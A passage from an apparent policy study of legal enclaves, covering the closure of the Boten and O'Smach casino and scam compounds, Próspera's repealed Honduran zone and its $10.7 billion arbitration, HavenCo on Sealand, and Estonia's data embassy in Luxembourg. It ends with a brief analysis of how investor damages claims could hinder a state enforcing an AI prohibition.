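In March 2011, after complaining to the developer many times, China cut off Boten's electricity and telecoms. Cutting telecoms was meant to stop proxy betting, in which somebody at the table plays for a boss in China who gives instructions by phone. In April China tightened access to the zone, and most Chinese visitors needed visas again. A reporter who visited in May still saw people betting by phone and over the internet, using Lao networks that cost more. The last casinos closed days later.

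This sequence suggests that the visa rules mattered most. The casinos survived for about two months without Chinese electricity or telecoms. Gamblers had already found another phone network, but they could not get round the visa rules as easily. The higher costs may still have contributed, since both the utility cutoff and the visa rules were in force when the casinos shut.

Other accounts give the Lao government a larger role. Land Matrix's *Deal #4114* (2013), an entry in a database of land deals, attributes the shutdown to Lao intervention under pressure from Beijing, and ChinaFile gives a similar account. Radio Free Asia's *Gambling a Foreign Hand* also dates an official closure to 2011. But Bangkok Post's *Laos ends gambling in former casino city* reports that Lao state media did not announce the end of gambling until April 2012, without saying when the casino had shut.

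Meanwhile, Huang told Forbes Asia that the casinos had closed only temporarily and did not rule out bringing in new operators. China's border measures therefore probably emptied the casinos, while the Lao government's decision kept them from reopening.

Ecotourism Laos' *Laos Ends Gambling in Boten* reports that the government acted when the developer began looking for another Chinese investor to buy the project. The government planned to take more control of security and remove some of the zone management's powers. It also reclassified Boten as a special economic zone, though Sixth Tone says the town had already received that status in 2003. The reclassification probably mattered less than the change in who controlled the police.

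A company from Yunnan began taking over the concession that April. The present operator's account of the town's history, *Boten Beautiful Land Specific Economic Zone*, says that the original concession holder lost its licence and most of the buildings then stood empty for several years. It is unclear whether Huang's company received anything for the remaining ninety years of its lease.

Antonella Diana cites Boten as proof that Laos can take back the freedom it grants an investor. But Laos did so only after China had cut off the customers, when the government had little casino income left to lose. That was a much easier test than closing a profitable zone would have been.

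The new concession, granted in 2016, excludes casinos. The railway between China and Vientiane opened in December 2021 with a station at Boten, and the town is now trying to earn its income from logistics, duty-free shopping and tourism. Huang had promised much the same in his 2003 brochures, including road and rail links from southern China to Bangkok and Singapore. With the railway, Boten can legally earn money from its position on the border, which it could not do when the casinos closed.

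### O'Smach

O'Smach is a Cambodian town opposite the Thai province of Surin. Its two large casino complexes had politically connected owners. The O'Smach Resort belongs to Ly Yong Phat, a Cambodian politician. In September 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned him and the resort over the abuse of trafficked workers in online scam centres.

The second complex, Royal Hill, belongs to the Lim Heng Group. The group's head, Lim Heng, has a royal title equivalent to a duke's and gave $20,000 to Cambodia's military in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026). The Star's *Cambodian casino empire tied to border scam compound* (2026) reports that Royal Hill leased three buildings to a Chinese national in March 2024, for two years at $200,000 a month. The rent was above the market rate. The buildings contained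 mock police stations and bank offices from several countries, which scammers used as backdrops when they impersonated officials.

Reuters found no evidence that the group itself took part in fraud or trafficking. But the group must have known about the allegations by September 2024, when its representative filed a legal complaint against two publishers whose outlets had reported that foreigners were being held there. Cambodia's government repeatedly described Royal Hill as just a hotel.

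Thailand and Cambodia fought over their disputed border for five days in July 2025, and again from 7 to 27 December. Thai jets bombed O'Smach on 8 December, according to VOD's *Scam Compounds Hit in Cambodia–Thailand Border Conflict*. Thai forces also shelled the O'Smach Resort, killing a security guard and wounding at least five other people. They struck at least six casino and hotel complexes along the border, according to *From Fraud to the Frontlines*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Nation's *Thai ‘advance-seize-hold’ moves shake Hun Manet’s standing* reports that Thai forces held both of the O'Smach complexes, about 500 metres from the border crossing, when the ceasefire began.

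The Thai military's stated reason was that Cambodian forces were using the complexes to launch drones, station troops and store weapons. *When Fraud Becomes Frontline*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives the official target in O'Smach as a "weapons storage facility". Cambodia's information ministry replied that the complexes were only hotels and casinos and housed no military or scam operations.

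CSIS found no independent confirmation of either account. It cites analysts who think military use is plausible, because scam compounds are often the most substantial buildings in a poor border area and their owners depend on political favour. An owner who needs the government's protection can hardly refuse its soldiers entry. Later visits by reporters disproved Cambodia's denial about the scams but did not confirm Thailand's claim about the weapons.

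Thai officials sometimes described the strikes as a "war against the Scam Army". This was popular in Thailand, where many people see Cambodia as a base for online fraud and an election was due in February. Pongkwan Sawasdipakdi, a lecturer at Thammasat University in Bangkok, told Fortune (2025) that bombing casinos let the military show the public that it was doing something about scams.

The Thai army's own account makes the seizure look like a military operation. Its spokesman, Winthai Suvaree, said that troops searched the buildings after taking control because the surrounding area had been used to threaten Thai personnel, and that the searches found evidence of fraud. He also said that Cambodia had not answered earlier requests from Thai police for joint inspections, according to The Nation's *Thai army rejects Cambodia claim over O’Smach district, cites GBC pact* (2026). Cambodia had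 not consented to a Thai police operation on its land or to an invasion.

Thailand's method of attack also endangered the scammers' captives. Witnesses said foreign workers could not leave during the strikes and had to keep working while explosions shook their building. Thai police have since investigated the fraud at Royal Hill, but that does not change the army's stated purpose for capturing it.

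The army began showing the site to outsiders within weeks. In February it took reporters through a six-storey building strewn with scam scripts and long lists of potential victims, according to The Star's *Cambodian scam compound yields trove of fraud evidence, Thai military says* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that on another tour in March, the Thai side described the area as a base for both the Cambodian military and criminals.

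*Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) reports on a tour of the O'Smach Resort on 7 April. The resort was a self-contained town of 80 hectares with 157 buildings, only 29 of which housed scam companies and their offices. The rest included huge dormitories, apartments, three-storey villas and restaurants serving food from several parts of China. Thai officers estimated that at least 10,000 people had lived there. Cranes and piles of bricks showed that the complex was still growing, though it was unclear whether the new buildings belonged to Ly Yong Phat.

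In one office, the workers had left snacks, American SIM cards and notes in Chinese on their desks. A 24-page script described "Mila", an invented widow who had made a fortune trading gold options, and even mentioned the girls who had bullied her as a child.

The Thai military organised these tours and could choose what visitors saw. The evidence of fraud is still strong, because Reuters also interviewed former Royal Hill workers, and the United States had sanctioned the O'Smach Resort more than a year before Thailand captured it. Wu mentions no weapons or other signs that Cambodian troops had used the buildings.

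Cambodia formally protested on 4 February, two days after a Thai-led inspection tour of the site. It said that the site was about 397 metres inside its territory, that it had not agreed to the visit, and that Thailand was trying to legitimise an occupation, according to The Star's *Thai encroachment at O’Smach in Cambodia raises security fears, deepens humanitarian impact* (2026). An interior ministry spokesman called the scam centres a pretext for military attacks.

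The Thai army replied that the ceasefire statement of 27 December allowed both sides to keep their troops where they were. The statement may explain why Thai soldiers can stay for now, but it does not settle who owns the land. In July, the Cambodian minister in charge of fighting online fraud told Reuters that his government was investigating alleged scams around Royal Hill and that Thailand should return the sites it had seized.

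The dispute was still unresolved in late August 2026. On 26 August, Cambodia's information minister again demanded that Thailand withdraw, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Calls on Thailand to Withdraw Forces and Return Occupied Cambodian Territory* (2026). The next day, observers from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, inspected Thai trenches, bunkers, barbed wire and shipping containers in the O'Smach area, according to the agency's *AOT-KH Inspects Thai Military Activities in O’Smach Area* (2026).

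Cambodia's defence ministry says the Thai positions prevent 98 families, or 366 people, from going home. The figures come from *ASEAN Observer Team Inspects Unlawful Thai Military Positions in Oddar Meanchey Province* (2026), a report by Cambodia's state-owned news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse.

The Star's *Thailand shows observers alleged O’Smach scam and military sites* (2026) reports that a Thai air chief marshal led journalists and ASEAN observers around an alleged scam compound in O'Smach on 7 September, so Thailand evidently still controlled access to it. In August, RANE's *Thailand and Cambodia Maintain an Uneasy Ceasefire* (2026) forecast that forward deployments and stalled border talks would prevent a return to normal relations through 2026.

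### Customers, host governments and soldiers

The three closures differed most in who controlled the land afterwards.

| | Mong La | Boten | O'Smach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power | China | China | Thailand |
| Main lever | Closed crossing and power cut | Utility cuts and visa rules, with pressure on Laos | Air strikes, shelling and ground troops |
| Time to closure | About 16 months from the first restrictions | About two months from the power cut | Under three weeks |
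| Who held the land afterwards | The same armed group | A new Chinese company, on Lao terms | The Thai army |
| What followed | Casinos reopened | A trade and logistics zone | A disputed military position |

China could easily close Mong La and Boten because their customers had to cross a border it controlled. Online fraud does not need visitors, since the victims stay at home and send their money electronically. Keeping visitors out would not have bankrupted Shwe Kokko, so Thailand had to rely on cutting its supplies. Border controls can still make it harder to bring workers and equipment into an enclave.

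Pressure on the host state can change who runs an enclave, which border measures cannot do. Laos had the legal authority to rewrite the Boten concession and enough control to enforce the new terms. Myanmar had neither troops nor officials in Mong La, so China would have gained little by complaining to Myanmar's government. Boten's recovery was not entirely the result of Lao policy, because the planned railway also gave it better prospects than Mong La.

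Force worked fastest, and no number of generators could have protected the complexes from it. It also gave Thailand access to every room and every document left behind, which China's border measures could not. But the damage went far beyond the scam compounds. The local authorities counted 650 houses hit in the December fighting, nearly 150 of them destroyed, and most of the 600 stalls in O'Smach's market stopped trading. Thailand now has to guard a site that it cannot lawfully redevelop or hand to a new owner without Cambodia's agreement.

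All three closures pushed people elsewhere, though the evidence is uneven. Mong La is the clearest case, because Zhao went on to build a much larger enclave in Laos. Boten's casino operators were small companies that disappeared in May 2011, and Huang's deputy reportedly left for a job in Thailand. Zhao's casino, also in Laos, stayed open, so closing Boten did not end the country's casino business.

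After the bombing of O'Smach, people left on foot with their belongings, and some trafficking victims joined crowds heading for Phnom Penh. Nobody has published a count of how many later returned to scam work. CSIS cites experts who expect the networks to move again, as some did when crackdowns in Myanmar pushed them into Cambodia. The gangs at O'Smach lost expensive offices and many documents, but their leaders may have lost little else. The Thai police general leading the investigation blamed Chinese gangsters for the fraud at Royal Hill but did not identify them.

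## Próspera in Honduras: private government protected by law

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán, in Honduras. Its developer, the US company Honduras Próspera Inc., relies for protection on a Honduran law, a contract and two treaties. It has no militia like the one at Shwe Kokko, and it has lost the kind of political patronage that still protects Zhao Wei in Laos. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2024. Próspera was still operating in September 2026, and its developer was claiming more than $10 billion from Honduras.

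### The 2013 law

The American economist Paul Romer had argued that poor countries should found "charter cities", new cities with better rules than the rest of the country. In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow them. Opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges, according to *Honduras* (2026), a hostile history of the project from the left-wing Spanish news site Tercera Información. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme unconstitutional in October 2012, before any city existed. Two months later, Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it.

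Congress then tried again, passing a new constitutional amendment in early 2013 and, that September, a law on employment and economic development zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's main pleading against Honduras, describes this as refining the idea into something the court could approve. The court approved it unanimously in May 2014, but that is weak evidence that the law was sound, given what had happened to the previous judges. The company objects to the 2024 ruling on similar grounds, saying that the next government had stacked the court.

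A ZEDE is legally a subdivision of Honduras, like a municipality but with far more autonomy. It can write its own regulations, collect taxes and run schools. A 21-member committee called CAMP supervises all the zones. The president chose its first members and Congress approved them, but after that the committee filled its own vacancies, so a newly elected government could not simply appoint its own people.

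Each zone's chief official is a technical secretary, who must be Honduran. CAMP appoints the technical secretary and can remove them, but in thinly populated areas the developer proposes the candidate. Próspera's first technical secretary was Tristan Monterroso, a pastor from Roatán who owned shares in the company. He put the shares in a blind trust, so he no longer managed them, but he still had a financial stake in the company he was supposed to supervise.

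Creating a zone normally required a two-thirds vote in Congress and a local referendum. The law made an exception for thinly populated areas along both coasts, where landowners could bring their property into a zone by signing a declaration before a notary and registering it, under procedures that CAMP set. Próspera began this way in December 2017, so the people of Crawfish Rock, the English-speaking village next to it, had no vote.

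### Government by contract

Próspera's council has nine members: the technical secretary, a secretary, a treasurer and six others. The council approves the zone's rules, which CAMP could then reject. The company chooses four members, and because decisions need a two-thirds majority, it can block any decision it dislikes.

Residents join by signing an "agreement of coexistence", a contract with the zone that sets out their rights and duties. They must also sign a contract with a general service provider, which runs services for a fee and can hold the job for up to 50 years. The developer calls this "governance-as-a-service" and expected it to bring in much of its profit, with most of the rest coming from property. Unlike anyone in Shwe Kokko, residents have a written contract they can enforce if the zone breaks its promises. But their government is also a business, and if they are unhappy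 with it, their main option is to leave.

Businesses can choose their regulations. A company in a regulated industry, such as medicine or finance, can adopt the rules of an approved foreign country, propose its own for approval, or operate under the zone's common-law code. It must also carry liability insurance, so insurers do some of the work that government inspectors do elsewhere.

The ZEDE law requires arbitration for disputes over contracts and property. In Próspera, these go to the Próspera Arbitration Center, which belongs to the developer's group and is one of the three companies now suing Honduras. Taxes are low, at about 5 per cent of personal income and 1 per cent of business revenue. Under the law, 12 per cent of a zone's tax revenue went to Honduras, in equal parts for the courts, the armed forces, municipal projects, and projects chosen by Congress and the president.

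### Which powers Honduras kept

On paper, the ZEDE law gave a zone a share of all five powers.

| Power | What the law gave the zone | What Honduras kept |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Its own land registry and planning | Sovereignty over the territory, and the power to expropriate |
| Entry | Terms for residents and businesses | Passports, identity documents and foreign relations |
| Armed force | Its own police, prosecutors and prisons | National defence |
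| Utilities | Regulation of ports, airports and public services | No specific power over utilities |
| Law and revenue | Civil and business rules, arbitration and taxes | The constitution, treaties, criminal law and a share of taxes |

The Honduran Criminal Code applied in every zone unless Congress approved a replacement, and so did other laws that create crimes or allow extradition. The ZEDE law lists money laundering, human trafficking and organised crime, so a scam compound in Próspera would have been as illegal as one in the capital.

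Enforcement was the weak point, because the law also required each zone to set up its own police, detectives and prosecutors. The Honduran judiciary appointed each zone's judges, but only from a list that CAMP proposed. A zone that used all these powers could have decided which Honduran crimes to investigate, much as Kings Romans did when it handled trouble before calling the Lao police. Próspera has not built a force that could keep Honduran police out.

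### Repeal without closure

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution. A constitutional change needs a second vote in the next year's session, and the government never got one. Congress also did not specify in the repeal what would happen to existing investors.

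The Supreme Court went further in 2024, ruling that the whole ZEDE system had been unconstitutional from the start. According to the company, the judges acknowledged that they had never before made a ruling retroactive in this way. They also offered existing investors some protection, but the company calls that passage nonsensical because it seems to both protect and deny their rights.

Even then, Próspera stayed open. The company accuses the Castro government of harassment but acknowledges that the government did not force the zone to cease operating. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (June 2026) reported that the developer was strengthening its hold on its land in Roatán.

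The arbitration gave Honduras a reason to be vague about whether the ZEDE rights still exist. The company argues that if Honduras says they don't, it has expropriated the investment and must pay compensation. A police operation to clear the site would have made that argument much easier. The government may also have had other priorities, but it has behaved as one would expect of a state that wants a zone gone and fears having to pay for it.

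### The stability guarantee

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor claim damages from a state before an international tribunal instead of the state's own courts. Honduras Próspera Inc. brought its case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which belongs to the World Bank. The company is suing mainly under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic.

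The claim rests on a legal-stability guarantee, a promise that the rules an investor relied on will stay in force for a fixed period. Under the ZEDE law itself, investors would keep their rights for at least ten years if Congress repealed the law, or longer if they had an agreement for a longer period.

The company says it is entitled to 50 years under the ZEDE rules because of an investment treaty that Honduras signed with Kuwait in January 2014. The treaty guaranteed those rules for at least 50 years. Both the ZEDE law and CAFTA-DR contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises an investor treatment as good as investors from other countries receive. The company argues that these clauses extend the Kuwaiti guarantee to Americans.

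Próspera also has a direct contract with Honduras, a stability agreement signed in March 2021 and amended that November, ten days before the election that Castro won. The ZEDE law let a zone's technical secretary sign such agreements on behalf of the whole country, so an official the developer had nominated could commit Honduras for decades.

The ten-year promise is the simplest part of the case because it was in the law that Congress repealed. The 50-year claim is more disputable, because a tribunal must first accept that an equal-treatment clause can import a guarantee from another treaty. The 2024 ruling may help Honduras less than it seems, since a state generally cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaching a treaty.

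*ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (Mealey's, 2025) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, which other reports round up to $10.8 billion. The company's valuation experts now estimate that its business plan would have been worth $10.6 billion on average. That is roughly a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP and about 64 times the $166 million the company says it had raised. Tribunals are often sceptical about the future profits of young businesses, so any award could be far smaller. The company also asks for restitution, meaning Honduras would restore its rights instead of paying.

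### The tribunal's rulings so far

Honduras first tried to have the case dismissed because the investors had not gone through its courts. It argued that it had made this a condition of arbitration in the 1980s, when its Congress approved the treaty that created ICSID. Foster (2025), in *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*, calls the attempt unprecedented. The tribunal rejected the objection on 26 February 2025, allowing the case to continue, but did not decide whether Honduras had broken any promise.

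ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, deals with whether to split the case into separate stages (bifurcation). The tribunal does not appear to have ruled on the merits yet, almost four years after the company filed its claim.

Castro's government also left ICSID in August 2024. This did not end the Próspera case, because withdrawal does not cancel consent that a state has already given. To avoid such a case, a government that expects to close a protected business would have to leave ICSID before the investor arrives, and even then the investor might be able to use another tribunal.

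Not every claim of this kind succeeds. In a separate dispute, the Mexican company JLL Capital sought $460 million from Honduras, but the tribunal decided in October 2026 that it had no jurisdiction (Sarmiento, 2026, *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*).

### The government of 2026

Nasry Asfura of the National Party, which had created the zones, became president in January 2026. His government rejoined ICSID on 16 August to attract foreign investment, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). But it has not revived the ZEDEs, which remain legally void, as Cruz (2026) notes in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*.

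The dispute worsened in September, when Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor", Alberto Hernández Franks. Lopez (2026) reports in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* that Dagoberto Aspra, the Honduran state's lawyer, said he had originally considered talks with the company. Instead, his office filed a criminal complaint accusing Hernández Franks and Jorge Colindres, the zone's technical secretary, of treason and usurping public functions.

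Aspra argues that no appointment made under the ZEDE system can be valid after the Supreme Court's ruling, according to Quintero's *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026). He also said that the arbitrators would inspect the investments in October, visiting Roatán and La Ceiba, a mainland port where Próspera has more land. The day after the complaint became public, Próspera proposed talks with state institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

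A settlement is still possible, since Aspra had also left room for an understanding. But a government from the party that invented the zones is now accusing zone officials of treason, so opposition to Próspera extends beyond Castro's party.

### The case for and against

Supporters point to the country's poverty and unstable politics. They argue that investors will not build a port that takes thirty years to pay off if the next president can cancel it, so a weak state needs a way to bind its future governments. Próspera's developer compares the zone to Dubai's financial centre, which has its own commercial law inside the United Arab Emirates. Owners joined voluntarily, and 90 per cent of a zone's workers had to be Honduran. The company says it created thousands of jobs and gave Crawfish Rock running water and English classes.

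The company claimed these benefits in its own pleading, where it also told the tribunal that 40 per cent of Crawfish Rock depends on the zone. That is evidence of jobs, but it also means many villagers would find it hard to oppose their main employer. The company also cited a 2022 poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named the zones as a principal reason for their vote. The poll is weak evidence of how popular the zones were, because voters can dislike a policy without choosing a president over it.

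Critics object most to how the law came about. Congress removed judges who had blocked the first version, and the new version let a committee supervise territory for decades without voters being able to replace it. Hernández, who led Congress at the time and later became president, was the zones' main promoter. An American court sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, but President Trump later pardoned him. His conviction makes it harder to present the zones as a refuge from Honduran corruption, although the case was not about them.

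Neighbours also had reason to worry about their land, since the law allowed Honduras to expropriate property for a zone's expansion. The arbitration supports the critics' point about democracy, because Honduran voters elected a government that had promised to end the zones, and they may now have to pay for 50 years of a policy they never approved.

The supporters are right that a promise is worthless if every new government can break it without consequence. But how long a guarantee lasts should depend partly on how much the public consented to it. Ten years would have been enough to protect a reasonable investor, and the fifty years reached through a treaty with Kuwait are much harder to defend.

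### Damages as an obstacle to an AI ban

Próspera's developer has mostly pursued finance, healthcare, property and manufacturing. The zone's clearest connection to AI is through its backers. Tercera Información names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Peter Thiel among the leading figures in the venture funds that support it. An investment from Altman does not mean that OpenAI intends to build there. The freedom to choose regulations could still appeal to an AI developer, and another country could offer the same guarantees.

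If a company lawfully built an AI data centre in such a zone, and the host state then joined an AI prohibition and closed it, the company could sue. A government that foresaw a claim worth a quarter of its economy might refuse to join the prohibition, or join but not enforce it. Honduras repealed its law despite the guarantees, so the threat of damages does not always stop a state, but it has probably made Honduras more careful about shutting Próspera down.

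The state's power to regulate for public safety would give it a good defence. Under CAFTA-DR, non-discriminatory rules to protect public health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation, except in rare circumstances. Tribunals have accepted similar arguments. The chemical company Methanex lost a claim against the United States in 2005 over California's ban on a petrol additive, and the tobacco company Philip Morris lost its case against Uruguay in 2016 over cigarette-packaging rules. A ban on dangerous AI that applied to every developer in the country would resemble these measures.

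But the Methanex tribunal made an exception for cases where the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A stability guarantee comes close to such a promise. How close depends on which laws it keeps from changing, and the ZEDE law would have helped Honduras because it ranked treaties above the zone's own rules and kept national criminal law in force. If Honduras had joined an AI prohibition and made the forbidden training a crime, it could have argued that investors were never protected from new criminal laws. Próspera's present claim is different, because Honduras abolished the zone's entire legal basis rather than banning one dangerous activity.

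CAFTA-DR also has a security exception, which allows a state to take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security or for its duties to maintain international peace. This wording leaves most of the judgement to the government. The exception would suit an AI ban well, particularly one that the UN Security Council had endorsed. But many older investment treaties have no such clause, and CAFTA-DR's might not cover a claim under a separate contract like Próspera's stability agreement.

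A plea of necessity is less promising. Under general international law, a state can break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Argentina used this defence for its emergency measures in the financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, and tribunals disagreed about whether it applied. A state that banned AI systems as a precaution, before they existed, would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent.

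A host state would therefore have a fair chance of winning, but defending the claim could take years and cost millions of dollars in legal fees. States that negotiate a prohibition could reduce the risk by agreeing that investors cannot claim damages for a state's compliance with it. The members of CAFTA-DR can already issue joint interpretations of their agreement that bind its tribunals. An interpretation that protected Honduras from an American company would need the support of the United States, which would have good reason to give it if it had joined the ban.

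Contracts are harder to fix, because a treaty between states does not automatically cancel a promise one of them made to a company. A compensation fund could cover those cases. It would only need to pay for the actual loss, and a developer that could sell its accelerators to permitted users would lose much less than the value of the whole site. Governments can avoid most of the problem by writing an exception for future AI rules into any new stability guarantee.

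## HavenCo and data embassies: servers placed under a different law

Próspera lets companies choose foreign regulations for almost any business. Other schemes have tried something similar for servers alone. HavenCo, a start-up that sold hosting from an old sea fort off England between 2000 and 2008, promised customers a place beyond every government's reach. Data embassies, which began with a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, protect one state's servers on another state's land.

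### Sealand and the twelve-mile limit

Sealand is a platform on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it in the Second World War to hold anti-aircraft guns. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio operator, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality, which no state has recognised.

The family's favourite legal argument comes from a 1968 case in which Britain prosecuted Bates and his son Michael for firearms offences on the fort. The court acquitted them because the Firearms Act applied only within Britain's ordinary territorial limits, which then ended three miles from shore. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) shows that the ruling was much narrower than Sealand's supporters say. The judge thought Parliament could pass laws for British subjects anywhere in the world, but had not done so in that Act.

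On 1 October 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, as the international law of the sea allows, which put Sealand inside them. The family replied that Sealand was already a state by then, so the extension could not affect it. That is true only if a gun platform can be a state, and a German court had rejected that idea in 1978, partly because a man-made platform is not a piece of the earth's surface and partly because Sealand's supposed citizens had no common life there. Courts in the United States and Italy had also let coastal states stop people from founding countries on artificial islands.

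Britain has never forced the family off. Grimmelmann says this is because the defence ministry is unwilling to use violence, which is a matter of public relations and gives the family no legal right to stay. HavenCo opened nearly thirteen years after the extension, and its founders knew the risk. They told investors in their business plan that, in the worst case, the company would accept British law and operate as an ordinary British hosting firm.

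### What HavenCo promised

HavenCo's two main founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met at a cryptography conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. Both wanted to build a "data haven", a place with fast servers and very permissive laws. Anguilla did not suit them, because it banned pornography and gambling and its courts could close a company down. Sealand's rulers were much more welcoming.

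HavenCo expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records where no court could demand them. It would also host casinos, pornography and anonymous payment systems, but would ban spam, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. The business plan predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. The founders hoped to then list the company on the stock market at a valuation of $500 million.

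HavenCo advertised that it would protect its servers by filling the machine rooms with nitrogen, so that nobody could enter without breathing equipment, and by keeping four guards on duty with heavy machine guns. It planned network links to several countries, with satellite as a backup. If attackers got through, the staff would switch off the server, perhaps destroy it, and refund the customer. Grimmelmann points out that this last measure would suit any government that only wanted the material offline.

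### Power, links and customers

Sealand had no power cable from shore and ran on generators. Fuel, food, drinking water and computers all had to come by boat. HavenCo could afford to run a few racks of servers this way because they need little power, but every repair and delivery depended on the North Sea weather.

The network links were worse. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and HavenCo went offline for two months when the company providing service through it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. The satellite link carried only 128 kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home connection at the time. Sending one gigabyte at that speed takes more than 17 hours. When attackers flooded the network with traffic, customers sometimes lost service for days.

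Much of the rest was for show. There was no nitrogen, and HavenCo kept visitors out of the leg that supposedly held the servers because there was almost nothing in it.

HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, so ten customers on that plan would have paid a total of $90,000 a year. Some may have paid more, but the total was far below $65 million. The company told a reporter in 2002 that it had been profitable since the previous year. Lackey later admitted that it had only been covering its immediate cash costs while its debts grew.

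### The quarrel with Sealand's rulers

HavenCo owed some of those debts to the Bates family. Its original agreement, based on an expectation of quick profits, included a schedule of large cash payments to Sealand. Michael Bates, who had taken over from his father as ruler and was also HavenCo's chief executive, at first let HavenCo delay the payments. In late 2001, an adviser to the family began to interfere in technical decisions and to worry that HavenCo was hurting Sealand's campaign for recognition. Hastings had left in 2000, and Lackey, who remained, started adding services without telling the family.

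Lackey and Sealand's ruling family fell out for good in May 2002. A Malaysian entrepreneur wanted to stream films from legally bought DVDs, letting only one customer watch each film at a time. The family refused because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act against them. Lackey thought the refusal made no sense, since Sealand could have written a law that allowed the service.

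That November Lackey agreed to hand over the company in return for repayment of its debts, a proper issue of shares and the right to resell its services. He says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his personal computers and still owed him $220,000. Michael Bates disputes this and says he also put a great deal of time into HavenCo and received almost nothing.

No independent court in Sealand could settle the dispute. Under Sealand's constitution, a tribunal could only advise the ruler, who made the decision. Lackey could have sued in another country, but he expected a foreign court to reject Sealand's sovereignty, which would have made the business worthless.

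HavenCo became quite conventional under the family's control. By 2007 its terms banned copyright infringement and pornography that was illegal in the European Union. Its website went offline in 2008.

### Why HavenCo failed

HavenCo's hosting was expensive and gave customers little protection. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. A company that kept its e-mails there still had offices and managers ashore, and a judge could order the managers to produce the e-mails or go to prison. Gambling sites had to set up companies in the countries where they took payments, and they usually then rented servers there too.

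Other potential customers had cheaper choices. Someone who disliked one government's rules could usually find a country with looser ones. The Tibetan government in exile, an early HavenCo client, later used a hosting company in Arkansas. Criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card.

HavenCo also had two legal problems. The first was the power of established states. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?* argues that governments beat HavenCo through the banks and other firms it relied on. The second problem was that no law bound Sealand's rulers. Grimmelmann thinks this was more important and writes that HavenCo "failed not from too much law but from too little".

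Grimmelmann is right about the takeover, but his claim does not fully explain HavenCo's failure. With ten customers and debts it could not pay, the company would probably have closed even with a reliable landlord. Sealand's lack of law mostly determined who got what was left of the company. British power also mattered, even without a raid, because fear of British action led the family to turn away the film business.

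HavenCo depended on Britain for its defence. Sealand's head of security said in 2001 that the British government would not let a foreign power or terrorists take the fort. When the fort caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only man on board.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a data centre that is located in one state but, by agreement, falls under another state's law. Estonia runs most of its public services online and wanted copies of its most important records outside the country, in case an attack or disaster destroyed the originals. e-Estonia (2020), the government's publicity service, lists ten datasets for backup, including the court files, the land registry and the population registry. The copies are in a data centre that belongs to the Luxembourg government, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation.

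The 1961 Vienna Convention protects ordinary embassies, but nobody knew whether it would protect servers. Laura Kask, who spoke for the project in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court. Estonia negotiated a separate agreement with Luxembourg, and the two prime ministers signed it on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament voted for it that November, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023).

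The agreement's full text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put it before parliament. No Luxembourg official, judge, soldier or police officer may enter the room without the approval of Estonia's representative, which is presumed in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. Luxembourg may not search or seize anything in the room. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, its data have the status of state archives, and Estonia may encrypt its communications.

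It is less obvious whose law applies inside. The agreement has no provision replacing Luxembourg's law with Estonia's, although people often describe a data embassy as foreign legal territory. International and European Union law govern the agreement itself, and Luxembourg's law fills the gaps. Estonia gets immunity from Luxembourg's enforcement, which in practice leaves it free to apply its own rules to its own data. The immunity does not cover people, so an Estonian technician who broke Luxembourg's law could face a Luxembourg court.

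Luxembourg keeps much of the control. It owns the building, protects it and collects rent. The two governments must agree on the equipment that Estonia installs, so Estonia cannot replace its storage servers with something else without Luxembourg's consent. Article 7 forbids any use of the room that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. If the two governments disagree about what this means, three arbitrators decide.

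Either side can also end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment to Estonia alone. This process is far more orderly than what happened to Lackey's computers and probably explains why a government would trust the arrangement with its land registry. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

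### The Saudi draft law

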